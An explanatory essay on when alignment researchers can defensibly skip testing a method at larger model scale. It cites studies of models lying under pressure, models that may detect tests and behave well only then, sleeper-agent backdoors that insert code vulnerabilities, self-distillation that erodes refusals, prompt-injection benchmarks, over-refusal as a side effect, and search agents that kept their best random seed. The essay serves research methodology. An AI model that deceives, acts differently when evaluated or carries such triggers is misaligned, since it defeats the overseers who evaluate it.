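# When it is defensible to skip a scaling check on an alignment method

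## What a scaling check is and what it means to skip one

An alignment method is a training or oversight technique meant to make an AI model behave as its developers intend. Researchers usually develop these methods on small language models, which are cheap to train, and hope the methods will also work on the much larger models that companies deploy. In a scaling check, researchers repeat the experiment on one or more larger or more capable models to see whether the result holds, but published work often doesn't include one.

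A hypothetical team has a two-billion-parameter model that lies under pressure. The model says the capital of Australia is Canberra when asked plainly, but says it is Sydney if the user offers a tip for a more welcome answer. Half an hour of extra training on one GPU removes most of the lying. The team cares about models with 70 billion parameters or more, and has to decide whether to repeat the work at that size before publishing.

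*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a real project much like this one. The researchers set AI agents to search for training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour. For deception, the agents worked on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports that the best method closed 82% of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score in one run, and 85% on average across several. The researchers then found that their selected method was still effective on a model 4.5 times larger. A model of that size has about nine billion parameters, well short of 70 billion.

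### Parameters, training and frontier models

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Together the parameters determine what the model writes in reply to a given text, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Nobody can work out a model's behaviour just by looking at its parameters, because most neurons, the model's small computing units, seem to take part in several features at once, according to a guide from the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*. To learn how a method affects a larger model, researchers generally have to try it on that model.

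Developers first pretrain a model on a vast body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further, but far more briefly, on chosen examples or rewards. Many alignment methods are forms of fine-tuning. Frontier models are the most capable models of their day. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) puts the hardware for training one at tens of thousands of graphics processors. Developers can afford to train at that size only once, and most outside researchers cannot do it at all, so these researchers study a proxy model, a smaller and cheaper model that stands in for the one of interest. The target scale is the size and capability of the models they want the result to apply to, and a result transfers if it holds at that scale.

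### The effect that a check compares

König and colleagues treat this kind of research as a problem of cause and effect, and their notation makes the idea of a scaling check exact. A training recipe, written ψ, is everything a developer controls in making a model: its architecture and size, the data, the random seeds and so on. A treatment *a* is a change to that recipe. An outcome *y* is whatever the researcher measures on the finished model. The effect of the treatment, given the recipe, is

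τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where y(a) is the outcome with the treatment, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and E is the expected value over whatever random variation remains. In the deception case *a* is the extra training and *y* is the share of pressured questions on which the model lies. If that share falls from 60% to 15%, τ is −45 percentage points.

A scaling check estimates the same quantity under a second recipe. If ψ′ is the 2-billion-parameter recipe and ψ is the 70-billion one, the check compares τ(a, y; ψ′) with τ(a, y; ψ). Since each effect is a difference between two models, the team needs both a treated and an untreated 70-billion model. A paper can therefore include a large model without running a scaling check. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports a 77.6% reduction in deception after reinforcement learning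 on an 8-billion-parameter model. The same comparison includes a 70-billion model, but the researchers only prompted it to be truthful and did not apply the reinforcement learning to it, so the comparison doesn't estimate the method's effect at 70 billion.

The untreated model's behavior may also change with size. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that deception tends to fall as open models grow, though parameter count explained only about a third of the variation between models. Suppose the untreated 70-billion model lies on 20% of the questions and the treated one on 5%. The effect has shrunk from 45 points to 15, but the method removed three quarters of the lying at both sizes. Chen and colleagues report the share of the available gap that a method closes, which is one way to handle this problem. A team that reports plain percentage points should say whether it expects the drop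 in points or the proportion of lying removed to stay constant.

### Which doubts a check addresses

König and colleagues use four kinds of validity, taken from the social sciences, to classify the ways a finding can go wrong.

| Kind of validity | General question | In the deception case |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given a finite and noisy sample? | Would the fall in lying appear again with other seeds and other questions? |
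| Internal | Did the treatment cause the change? | Did the extra training reduce the lying, or did some other difference between the two models? |
| External | Does the effect hold for the recipe of interest? | Does the method also work at 70 billion parameters? |
| Construct | Do the treatment and the outcome stand for what the researcher means by them? | Does the benchmark measure deception? |

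A scaling check mainly tests external validity, the degree to which an effect found in one setting holds in another. König and colleagues add that experiments on proxy models alone cannot establish external validity. The check does little for a badly controlled experiment, because repeating it on a model with 70 billion parameters doesn't improve the controls.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) shows that internal validity takes a different sort of work. Before fine-tuning, the method teaches a model that unsafe behaviour belongs only to a context marked by an invented word. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice inside that context and tested it outside. They also fine-tuned a control model with the same prompts but without the earlier lessons. Its misbehaviour did not fall, so the prompts alone cannot explain the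 method's effect.

Model size can also affect construct validity. According to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), larger open models are better at telling a test from ordinary use, and this ability follows a power law in model size. If a 70-billion-parameter model lies less on a deception benchmark after training, it may have become more honest, or it may have detected the test and behaved well for that reason. Chen and colleagues, who ran separate searches on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, guarded against this by rejecting any method that raised the model's awareness of being evaluated. Without a guard like this, a scaling check can end up measuring honesty at one size and test detection at another.

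### What a check can test

König and colleagues consider a proxy recipe externally valid only if the two effects are equal. Few claims about alignment methods require equal effects. Often the team only wants to know whether the method does anything useful at the larger size.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a check of this modest kind. On a 120-billion-parameter model, their method cut the rate of risky advice from 49% to 21%, and the average rate of misbehaviour on six other tests from 41% to 17%. On a 30-billion model of the same family, it was not consistently effective. At 550 billion, it reduced the broader misbehaviour significantly but made no notable difference to the risky advice. The researchers had tuned their settings, such as the amount of training data, only at 120 billion, so the settings rather than the method may explain the weaker results at the other sizes. A check with frozen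 settings tests only one configuration, so a team that wants to test the method itself has to retune at each size, which takes more training runs.

An effect can also persist in larger models but shrink. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied a technique that does not change a model's parameters. It takes the average difference in the model's internal activity between refusing and complying with a harmful request, and adds that difference back while the model runs. The paper tested models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and fitted a curve to the peak effect, y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x), with x in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7 billion, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. A scaling check that tested only whether the effect existed would pass this method, even though the effect shrank by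 more than half. A curve with three constants can fit almost any decline across three models, so the formula is not a reliable way to predict the effect at other sizes. The experiment also covered only refusal in an old family of models.

Many papers claim that a new method beats an old one, and a scaling check of that claim has to include both methods. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared fine-tuning algorithms on grade-school mathematics problems. These problems don't test alignment, but developers use the same algorithms to align models. At 1.5 billion parameters, the algorithm SimPO came last of the five that learn from a fixed set of data, with 38.7% of answers correct, and plain supervised fine-tuning came first with 54.4%. At 7 billion, SimPO came first with 85.8%, while supervised fine-tuning, at 76.4%, barely improved on the model without fine-tuning.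 Anyone who chose between the two from the 1.5-billion results would have picked the worse one for the larger model.

A method can also have side effects that its safety score doesn't show. *EOPSA* (2026) presents a safety-training method and includes a test on a 14-billion-parameter model. The average safety score rose from 79.6% to 99.2% and reasoning scores hardly changed, but refusals of harmless requests rose fourfold, from 1.6% to 6.6%. Chen and colleagues met the same problem in their search on a 32-billion-parameter model. Their rules rejected 73 of 340 scored attempts, 69 of them for refusing too much, and the rejected attempts included the one with the highest safety score. In their small-model results, the selected deception method also lowered the score on an instruction-following test by roughly ten points. Their capability rule allowed this because the test was too small to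 confirm a drop of that size.

### Size and capability

Parameter count is easy to state but only loosely tied to what a model can do. In Li's experiments, the untreated 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% on the mathematics problems, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2%. The larger model scored lower because it often gave its answers in the wrong format, not because it was worse at arithmetic. Under lenient marking it reached 62.9%. A check that moved from the smaller model to the larger would have mixed a change in size with a change in answer formatting.

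Training history matters at least as much as size for safety. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models that share an architecture and training process and differ only in size. Safety rose with size, with diminishing returns beyond about four billion parameters, but how developers had fine-tuned a model affected its balance of safety and usefulness more than its size did. The parameter counts of frontier models are also often secret. For Anthropic's own models, Chen and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of ability, and had a model rated 156 devise training data for an early version of one rated 158. This was a new search at the higher level of capability, so it does not count as a scaling check on the Gemma method.

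The team with the deceptive 2-billion-parameter model should therefore ask which differences at the target scale worry it. If the worry is that more capable models lie better, a recent 30-billion-parameter model may be a better check than an old 70-billion-parameter one.

### Four things that people call skipping

The plainest case is never checking: the team publishes its result at 2 billion parameters and nobody plans a further test.

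Postponing a scaling check is different from skipping it, and is ordinary practice within a project. Chen and colleagues' agents made more than 150 attempts on deception with the small model, and the researchers tested only the selected method on the larger one. Testing every discarded attempt at both sizes would have added very little. Postponing a check between projects is riskier, because a check that isn't tied to a particular date or event can easily end up never being run.

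A team may also leave the check to others, usually to a company that owns large models. *Position* (2025) proposes a policy based on this division of labour, which would require frontier laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their models for outsiders to study. The proposal depends on safety interventions found in small models "reliably transfer[ring]" to their large counterparts, and the paper cites steering experiments in which transferred interventions typically came within 5–10% of those made directly for the larger model. O'Brien and colleagues got uneven results within a single model family, which is a reason to doubt that training methods in general transfer this reliably. Leaving the check to others also requires releasing the code and data they need to run it, and they must have some reason to do so.

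Finally, a team can replace the full check with a partial test that needs less compute. It might stop at 9 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, or run one seed instead of five. It might also keep the 70-billion model and simplify the treatment. Li simplified the treatment at 7 billion, where full fine-tuning exceeded the available hardware, by training only a small set of added parameters. A comparison at 3 billion suggested that this made little difference. König and colleagues warn that a substitute treatment lets the experiment run at the target scale but introduces a new doubt, because it may measure the effect of something other than the original treatment. In their example, from privacy research, scientists fine-tune a model repeatedly on private data to imitate a single pass during pretraining, and so overestimate how much the model leaks.

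### What "defensible" means

Whether skipping a scaling check was defensible depends on what the researchers knew at the time. A method's later success or failure at 70 billion parameters does not by itself show whether a team was justified in stopping at 2 billion. What the researchers knew should include what they could easily have looked up. Since Li's results were published, for instance, a team that ranks fine-tuning algorithms on one small model has had reason to expect that the ranking may not hold for larger models.

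Whether a team can defensibly skip the check depends largely on what the paper claims, since a claim about one small model needs no support from a large one. If the claim extends further, it also matters how often similar results have transferred and whether the team has a mechanistic reason to expect transfer, meaning an explanation of why the method works that also gives grounds to expect it to work at the target scale. Another factor is the cost of the check relative to the chance that its result would change what anyone does next. How others will use the finding matters too, because a developer who cites it as evidence that a deployed model is safe needs more from it than a researcher looking for ideas. Whatever its budget, a team that skips the check can easily state the sizes it tested.

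## Existence proofs and proposed solutions

An existence proof shows that something can happen in at least one real case, such as an alignment method working on one model, without claiming how widely it happens. Researchers claim much more when they propose a solution, which is a method they recommend to developers for use on models beyond those they tested. A short argument seems to show that no existence proof needs a scaling check, but it is hard to decide which papers the argument covers.

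### The argument from existence

The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers owe evidence only for what they claim.
2. "This can happen" is true if it has happened in one sound case.
3. Nothing that happens in a larger model can undo what happened in the small one.
4. Researchers who claim only that something can happen therefore owe nobody a scaling check.

Let E(m) mean that the effect occurs in model m. An existence proof asserts

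∃m E(m)

which reads "there is at least one model in which the effect occurs". A proposed solution asserts something closer to

∀m (K(m) → E(m))

or "the effect occurs in every model of kind K", where K includes models larger than any the researchers tested. One sound result at two billion parameters proves the existence claim, and no result at 70 billion could refute it. The same result gives the claim about every model a single supporting instance, and one failure at 70 billion would refute that claim. People who propose a solution usually tolerate a few exceptions, so "most models of this kind" is often a fairer reading. But "most" also needs evidence from more than one model.

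The argument depends on the existence proof being sound. The effect must be more than noise, the treatment must have caused it, and the test must measure what the researchers say it measures. If any of these conditions fails, the result proves nothing, whatever the size of the model. A team can settle all three on the small model.

Published claims rarely contain an explicit "some" or "every". Authors tend to write just that a method reduces deception. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) calls unquantified statements, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", generics, and warns that they can lead people to overgeneralise, especially when different audiences interpret them differently. The word "can" doesn't always remove the ambiguity. "Training can stop language models from lying" might mean that it stopped one model or that it would stop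 any of them. "This can happen in a frontier model" is an existence claim about frontier models specifically, so only a case from a frontier model proves it.

A critic might reply that nobody cares about one small model for its own sake. *The Logic of Proof of Concept Research* treats projectability, the likelihood that a result applies in a broader range of contexts, as a key characteristic of work that shows something is possible. If that is right, an existence proof usually invites readers to generalise, whatever it literally claims. There is also no agreed standard for how far such a result should project. Elliott (2019), in *Proof of Concept Research*, notes that the criteria for evaluating this research remain poorly specified.

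The critic is right about much published work, but an existence proof can matter without any projection if it contradicts a belief about all models. If developers think that safety training always removes hidden behaviour, one model that keeps it after training proves them wrong. By contrast, few people doubted that extra training could make some two-billion-parameter model lie less. A team that claims only this can easily defend skipping a scaling check, but its readers learn almost nothing they didn't expect.

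### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Psychologists had this dispute decades before alignment researchers did. Douglas Mook wrote *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) to answer critics who dismissed laboratory studies because their findings might not hold in everyday life. He replied that experimenters often don't intend to generalise in this way, and that preoccupation with external validity can lead people to dismiss good research. He described four cases in which an artificial setting is acceptable or even preferable, and each has a counterpart in work on small models.

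In the simplest case, the experimenter asks whether something can happen rather than whether it typically does. An example is getting one language model to hide a goal from its trainers. In Mook's next case, an experiment tests a prediction about the laboratory itself. For example, the theory that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply can fairly be tested on a small safety-trained model.

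An experimenter can also show how strong a phenomenon is by producing it under conditions that should prevent it. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports that models trained on their own safe replies became willing to help with harmful requests. Researchers can also create conditions with no counterpart in real life, as when they plant false beliefs about cake baking in a model to see whether an auditing tool can find them.

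Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, thought that Mook might have conceded too much by saying that laboratory data need not generalise, because an artificial observation may be exactly what a test of a theory requires. In Chow's example, someone sees a wet freeway and supposes that it rained. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are much better evidence of rain than wet streets in a nearby town, even though the streets look more like the freeway, because someone could have washed the streets. In the same way, a small model that researchers can retrain many times may test a theory better than a large one that resembles a commercial product.

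Mook and Chow both defend experiments that answer a question about possibility or theory. Neither defence applies to a team that wants developers to adopt its method, because that team does intend to generalise.

### Effects that do occur

Brauer and Kennedy (2023), in *On effects that do occur*, accept Mook's defence but object to how social psychologists have used it. They distinguish effects that "can be made to occur", under conditions the experimenter chose to bring them out, from effects that "do occur" with reasonable frequency in people's lives. They think social psychologists study almost only the first kind, and so rarely learn which of their findings matter.

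The main example concerns fluency, the psychological term for how easily people process a word. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, asked 20 students to rate the danger of ten invented food additives on a scale from 1 to 7. Five had easy names, such as Magnalroxate, and five had hard ones, such as Hnegripitrom. The hard names averaged 4.12 and the easy ones 3.70. A second study with 15 students and the same names found a larger gap, and a third found a similar effect with six names of amusement-park rides.

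Bahník and Vranka (2017), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, replicated the original result with the original ten names. The relationship disappeared when they used 50 new names generated by a standard procedure. In a final study with new names, it reappeared only when pronounceability was confounded with word length. Brauer and Kennedy list nine features of the original experiment that the effect might depend on, including the choice of names and the use of students at one American university.

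Brauer and Kennedy conclude that Song and Schwarz found an effect that can be made to occur, but the evidence also allows a harsher reading. Brauer and Kennedy wonder whether the hard-to-pronounce names also happened to sound dangerous. If so, the experiment did not show even once that difficulty of pronunciation can raise perceived risk, and showed only something about ten particular words. Testing a new set of words exposed the problem without a more realistic setting.

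The team with the deceptive two-billion-parameter model should take the same precaution. Its training might stop the model from lying when a user offers a tip but not when the user threatens to complain. The team could find this out for very little money by testing the same small model with new questions and new kinds of pressure. Until it does, it doesn't know what effect it would be checking at 70 billion parameters.

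Brauer and Kennedy compare psychology with drug development. Every year pharmacologists create or screen thousands of molecules to find ones that alter a biochemical process under highly specific conditions. They refine the promising molecules, then test them for toxicity, in animals, in healthy volunteers at low doses, and in large trials with patients. More than 99% turn out to be useless. Brauer and Kennedy argue that psychology frequently stops at the molecule stage.

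The comparison supports individual researchers who skip a scaling check. Nobody blames a chemist for reporting an effect in a dish without having run a clinical trial, and doctors don't prescribe the molecule based on that report. The comparison is less reassuring about alignment research as a whole, because a developer can take a method straight from a paper and use it on a large model, while a drug company has to complete the later tests before it can sell the drug. The 99% figure describes molecules in living bodies, so it doesn't indicate how many alignment methods would fail.

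### A failure and a fix

Suppose one paper reports that a training method made a small model harmful, and another reports that a method made a small model honest. Both results show that the effect occurs in at least one model, so the argument from existence applies equally to both, but other people can do different things with them.

A failure found in a small model is useful even without a scaling check. It shows that the training method is not always safe, and it gives developers a reason to test their own models. If the failure does not happen in large models, developers will have run some unnecessary tests or, at worst, abandoned a useful method too soon. A fix is useful mainly if it works on the models that people deploy. If developers rely on it and it fails at that size, they may release a harmful model while believing it to be safe. It is therefore reasonable to ask for a scaling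 check more often with fixes than with failures, even though the logic is the same in both cases.

A fix can fail to carry over for reasons other than model size. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. One remedy is to find the direction in the model's internal activity associated with the misbehaviour and remove it while the model runs. This reduced misbehaviour in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. But when the researchers instead removed a direction found in a copy of the same base model trained on insecure computer code, the medical model's misbehaviour increased. Both models were the same size, so a scaling check of the original remedy would have missed the problem.

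Other fixes hold up better when the data change. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that most attempts to retrain misaligned models reduced emergent misalignment to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it. The study's supporting results came from models with seven and eight billion parameters. These varied results support a broader claim than an existence proof because they show that the remedy doesn't depend on one particular pairing of cause and fix, but they don't show that it works at 70 billion parameters.

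Sometimes a fix serves only as evidence in an existence proof about something else. Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether their AI agents could find any working methods. A method that works on a small model is evidence that the agents could, even if it later fails on a large one. A developer who wants to use that method still needs the scaling check.

### Null results on small models

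People mostly use null results, which are findings of no effect, for reassurance. The reassuring conclusion from "We trained a small model this way and it didn't become harmful" is that no model trained this way becomes harmful. That is a claim about every model, even though the result itself sounds at least as modest as an existence proof.

The self-distillation study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows how badly a test on a small model can mislead. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. In the version tested across model sizes, the model first replies to a request with an extra cue attached, such as the single word "Excellent". The researchers then train it to give that reply without the cue. Recursive self-distillation repeats the procedure, with each updated model as the next teacher. The training set was 20 harmful requests, which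 all the original models refused or answered safely.

The models nevertheless became much less safe. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, training with "Excellent" raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's compliance rate from 31% to 97%. For Phi-4, a model of the same size from another family, the rate rose from 26% to 94%. An unrelated cue, "I like Owls", also produced large increases. The control cue, "Do not help with my request", did not make the models more compliant.

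The researchers then ran the "Excellent" version on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The 0.6-billion-parameter model complied with fewer harmful requests after training than before. The increase in compliance grew with model size. At 32 billion parameters it reached 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests.

Part of this trend arises because the smaller models were more compliant to begin with, so they had less room to get worse. For the largest models, the benchmark has little room left to show a bigger rise. The 14-billion model's score on SORRY-Bench already rose 66 points, no less than the 32-billion model's. The researchers suggest that larger models also respond more strongly to a cue in the prompt, which strengthens the effect of each round of training. More broadly, they hypothesize that the effect occurs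 because a small shift in the first few words builds up over the rounds.

A team that had tried this only at 0.6 billion parameters could defensibly have published its null result for that model, but it could not have told developers that recursive self-distillation is safe. A scaling check would have prevented that claim. Results also depend on how hard researchers look for a failure. In early trials, training on random harmless requests caused no misalignment. The researchers then used a search procedure to select harmless requests likely to do damage, and training on those raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's compliance from 31% to as much as 83%.

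The positive finding at 14 billion parameters needed no test at other sizes, because one case is enough to disprove the claim that training a safe model on its own safe replies always leaves it safe. For the same reason, the researchers could fairly report the most harmful usable stage of training, which they selected on held-out questions. Estimating how much harm self-distillation typically does would require the average over ordinary training runs.

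### Modest results under general titles

Song and Schwarz, whose paper's title includes "It Must Be Risky", tested only 16 names: ten invented names for food additives and six Native American names for amusement-park rides. They suggest that hard-to-pronounce product names might alert consumers to hazards. Brauer and Kennedy consider this conclusion unwarranted because the statistical analysis treated the names as fixed, so it supports no inference about other names. They estimate the risk of a false positive at about 30% when generalising beyond the ten additives.

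Papers about alignment methods can have the same mismatch, as when the title announces a cure for deception but the experiments cover one small model. The authors can point to a careful sentence in the discussion, but many people will read only the title and abstract, so it seems fairest to hold authors to the broadest claim they make in a prominent place. Otherwise they could get attention for a general claim while having to support only a narrow one.

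Some titles rightly claim only that a problem can occur. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses "can", and its evidence comes from models in which the researchers deliberately induced clear, controlled failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also put "can" in their title, but they summarise their experiment on model size as showing that the problem "is more severe for larger models". That is a general claim about larger models based on one model family and one cue. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they note that the work covers two families and no models above 32 billion parameters.

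Authors can fix a mismatch between a claim and its evidence by rewording the claim, which takes far less work than a scaling check. Brauer and Kennedy recommend replacing "we have shown that X causes Y" with a statement that X can influence Y under the circumstances described. They also endorse a section on "constraints on generality", where authors name the populations they expect a finding to apply to. For an alignment method, this section should give the model families, model sizes and kinds of misbehaviour. Reviewing rules on the scope of claims also encourage authors to state such limits.

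### Model organisms

Much of the alignment research defended as existence proof uses model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study a failure they know is there. The term comes from biology, where scientists study a disease in mice to learn about it in humans. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) made the case for this work at Anthropic and was explicit about how much a demonstration can prove.

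Hubinger and colleagues describe a spectrum of realism for demonstrations of undesirable model behaviour. In the least realistic demonstrations, which they call "merely existence proofs", researchers train or prompt a model to do something undesirable and confirm that it can. A more realistic demonstration finds the behaviour without such direct instruction, but in a set-up that favours it. It is more realistic still if the behaviour appears in training much like a developer's normal practice, and most realistic if it appears in training that developers designed to prevent it. They expect to learn how likely the behaviour is only from demonstrations towards the realistic end.

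In a later talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) gave two purposes for model organisms. If researchers work out how to build safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), they can test them on model organisms. If they don't, model organisms can demonstrate the risk and help to justify a pause or some other drastic step. His example was the "sleeper agents" work, in which the team trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code when they took the year to be a later one. Further training in helpful, honest and harmless behaviour didn't remove this. The result proves that safety training can fail to remove a planted behaviour, but it doesn't show how often such behaviour arises when nobody plants it. A commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* similarly argued that a proposed experiment would give little evidence about whether a model "wants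 to" misbehave or does so because its training left it no choice.

When researchers report that a tool found the hidden behaviour in one model organism, they usually want readers to believe that it would find hidden behaviour elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as an open question. They ask how success in catching failures changes with model size, and whether alignment techniques will keep working as AI systems become more capable.

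Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that such results can vary greatly even among models of about one billion parameters. They used seven training techniques to give models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tried to detect the quirks with four tools that read or alter a model's internal activity. A tool's success depended strongly on the training method, and the quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a realistic stage of ordinary training. A developer who had seen a tool succeed on one conventionally trained model organism would have overestimated it.

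An organism can also be poorly made, even if it shows the planted behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose that researchers also check whether it keeps the general abilities of the model it came from and whether its writing and internal activity look natural. In 80 published organisms built on a two-billion-parameter model, conversation quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's score, and the score for natural-looking reasoning to 47%. Retraining with a different technique recovered much of the loss. In a separate set of 19 organisms, one detection tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

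These problems concern the soundness of a case, and researchers can fix them without a larger model. Small models have an advantage here, because researchers can train more of them. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 organisms at about one billion parameters, which few teams could afford to do at 70 billion. If the budget allows either one large organism or dozens of varied small ones, the small ones will often be the better first choice for testing a tool. A claim about frontier models will still need evidence from larger models.

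### One result in three wordings

Suppose the team with the deceptive two-billion-parameter model finds that half an hour of extra training reduces how often the model lies under pressure, from 60% of questions to 15%. The team could describe this result in three ways, and each would require a different amount of evidence.

| Type of claim | What the team writes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
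| Existence proof | "Extra training can remove most of the lying under pressure from a language model. We did this in one model with two billion parameters." | Several random seeds, fresh questions, and a control model that had the same amount of training on neutral examples |
| Scoped method claim | "In open chat models with one to three billion parameters, this training removes most lying under pressure." | All of the above, on several model families and at both ends of the size range, with other kinds of pressure and tests for side effects |
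| Proposed solution | "Developers can use this training to make their models honest." | All of the above, plus a scaling check at or near the target scale, or a strong mechanistic reason to expect transfer |

The existence proof takes the least work to support, and the team can defend it without testing a larger model, but it will surprise few people. The team might make it more interesting by trying to prove something researchers doubt, for instance that half an hour of training can stop the lying without making the model refuse harmless requests more often. That would need one more measurement on the same small model.

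A scoped method claim is often the best choice for a team with little money, because other researchers can use the result and the team can test the whole claim on cheap hardware. The claimed range has to match the experiments, however. A team that has tested a single model is already generalising if it claims that its method works on "models with one to three billion parameters", and failing to test other models in that range is as much a fault as skipping a scaling check would be in a paper with a larger claim.

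The proposed solution doesn't specify a model size, so developers will reasonably assume it applies to theirs. It also covers honesty in general, although the team measured only lying under pressure. A scaling check could show that the training still works at 70 billion parameters, but it wouldn't justify the broader claim about honesty.

A team that believes in its method but lacks the resources for the check could also write, "We expect this to work on larger models, but we have not tested it on any." Readers then know why the result might matter and who still has to do the testing. Someone may later cite the paper as if it had offered a solution, but only by ignoring that statement.

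## How often small-model results have held on larger models

A team that says it expects its method to work on larger models needs a reason, and the most obvious one is the track record of similar methods. Skipping the scaling check would be a small risk if nine in ten methods that worked at 2 billion parameters also worked at 70 billion, but developers would be unwise to adopt an unchecked method if only one in ten did. Nobody has measured this rate for alignment methods. But a few alignment studies have tested a method at more than one model size, and larger studies of other kinds of training give some idea of what to expect.

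### One method on a production model

Anthropic's fellowship programme produced two such studies in 2026, with different outcomes. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) described AI agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem stands in for a future one in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The weak teacher was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student had 4 billion. In the main task, the teacher judged which of two chat replies was better, and the student learned from those judgements, including the wrong ones.

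The researchers scored each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

"Student" is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, "teacher" is the teacher's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the student's accuracy when trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

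Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The researchers first tested the agents' methods on new subjects. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the best method's PGR as 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much weaker on code.

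Wen and colleagues then adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Their best configuration raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models, where another method had scored 0.97.

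The method uses the student's preferences before training to work out which of the teacher's labels are probably wrong. It corrects those labels, trains the student on them, and repeats. On the production data, the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they drew out those preferences badly, because they only asked the model to answer "A" or "B" in a single token and didn't let it reason first.

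### Ten methods on somewhat larger models

In August, Chen and colleagues had much more success carrying results over to larger models. They searched for fixes to ten kinds of misbehaviour using open models with two to seven billion parameters. For each kind, they took the leading methods from the search and picked the one that did best on a benchmark the search agents had never seen. They then applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. All ten methods kept their gains on that benchmark.

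*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) also reports results from Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents a scenario and tries to provoke the alignment failure over several turns of conversation. According to the paper, none of the ten methods made the larger model less safe under this audit than it was without treatment.

Ten successes out of ten is encouraging, but it doesn't show that transfer is nearly certain. If each method had a 74% chance of transferring, independently of the others, all ten would still succeed about one time in twenty. In fact the results were not independent, because they came from the same kind of agent, the same search procedure and only five small models. The standard was also modest, since a method passed if it still improved on the untreated model. The jumps in model size were shorter than the 35-fold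 jump that matters to the team with the deceptive two-billion-parameter model.

### What might explain the difference

The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Wen and colleagues, April | Chen and colleagues, August |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the jump | From 4 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4, whose size is not public | 1.8 to 4.7 times |
| What guided the search | One chat dataset | Three to five benchmarks for each failure |
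| How the researchers chose what to test | One of the top-scoring methods | The leading method with the best score on an unseen benchmark |
| Training at the larger size | Production system and production data | The same kind of brief fine-tuning as on the small model |
| Methods tested at the larger size | One | Ten |

Chen and colleagues found direct evidence that the number of benchmarks matters even when model size doesn't change. They ran one search against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so it made the model worse on the second. They also ran three searches on jailbreaks, each with a different single benchmark, and the winning methods made almost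 no difference on average on benchmarks that weren't used in their search.

The agents in the April study searched on a single dataset and could submit unlimited attempts. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Part of their high score may therefore reflect a close fit to that dataset, although the best method's 0.94 on mathematics shows that the method also generalized beyond it.

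How the researchers selected methods may matter less. Chen and colleagues audited deception methods from different points in their ranking, on a scale where lower scores are safer. The untreated model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. On this audit, at least, the top-ranked method did no better than the middling one.

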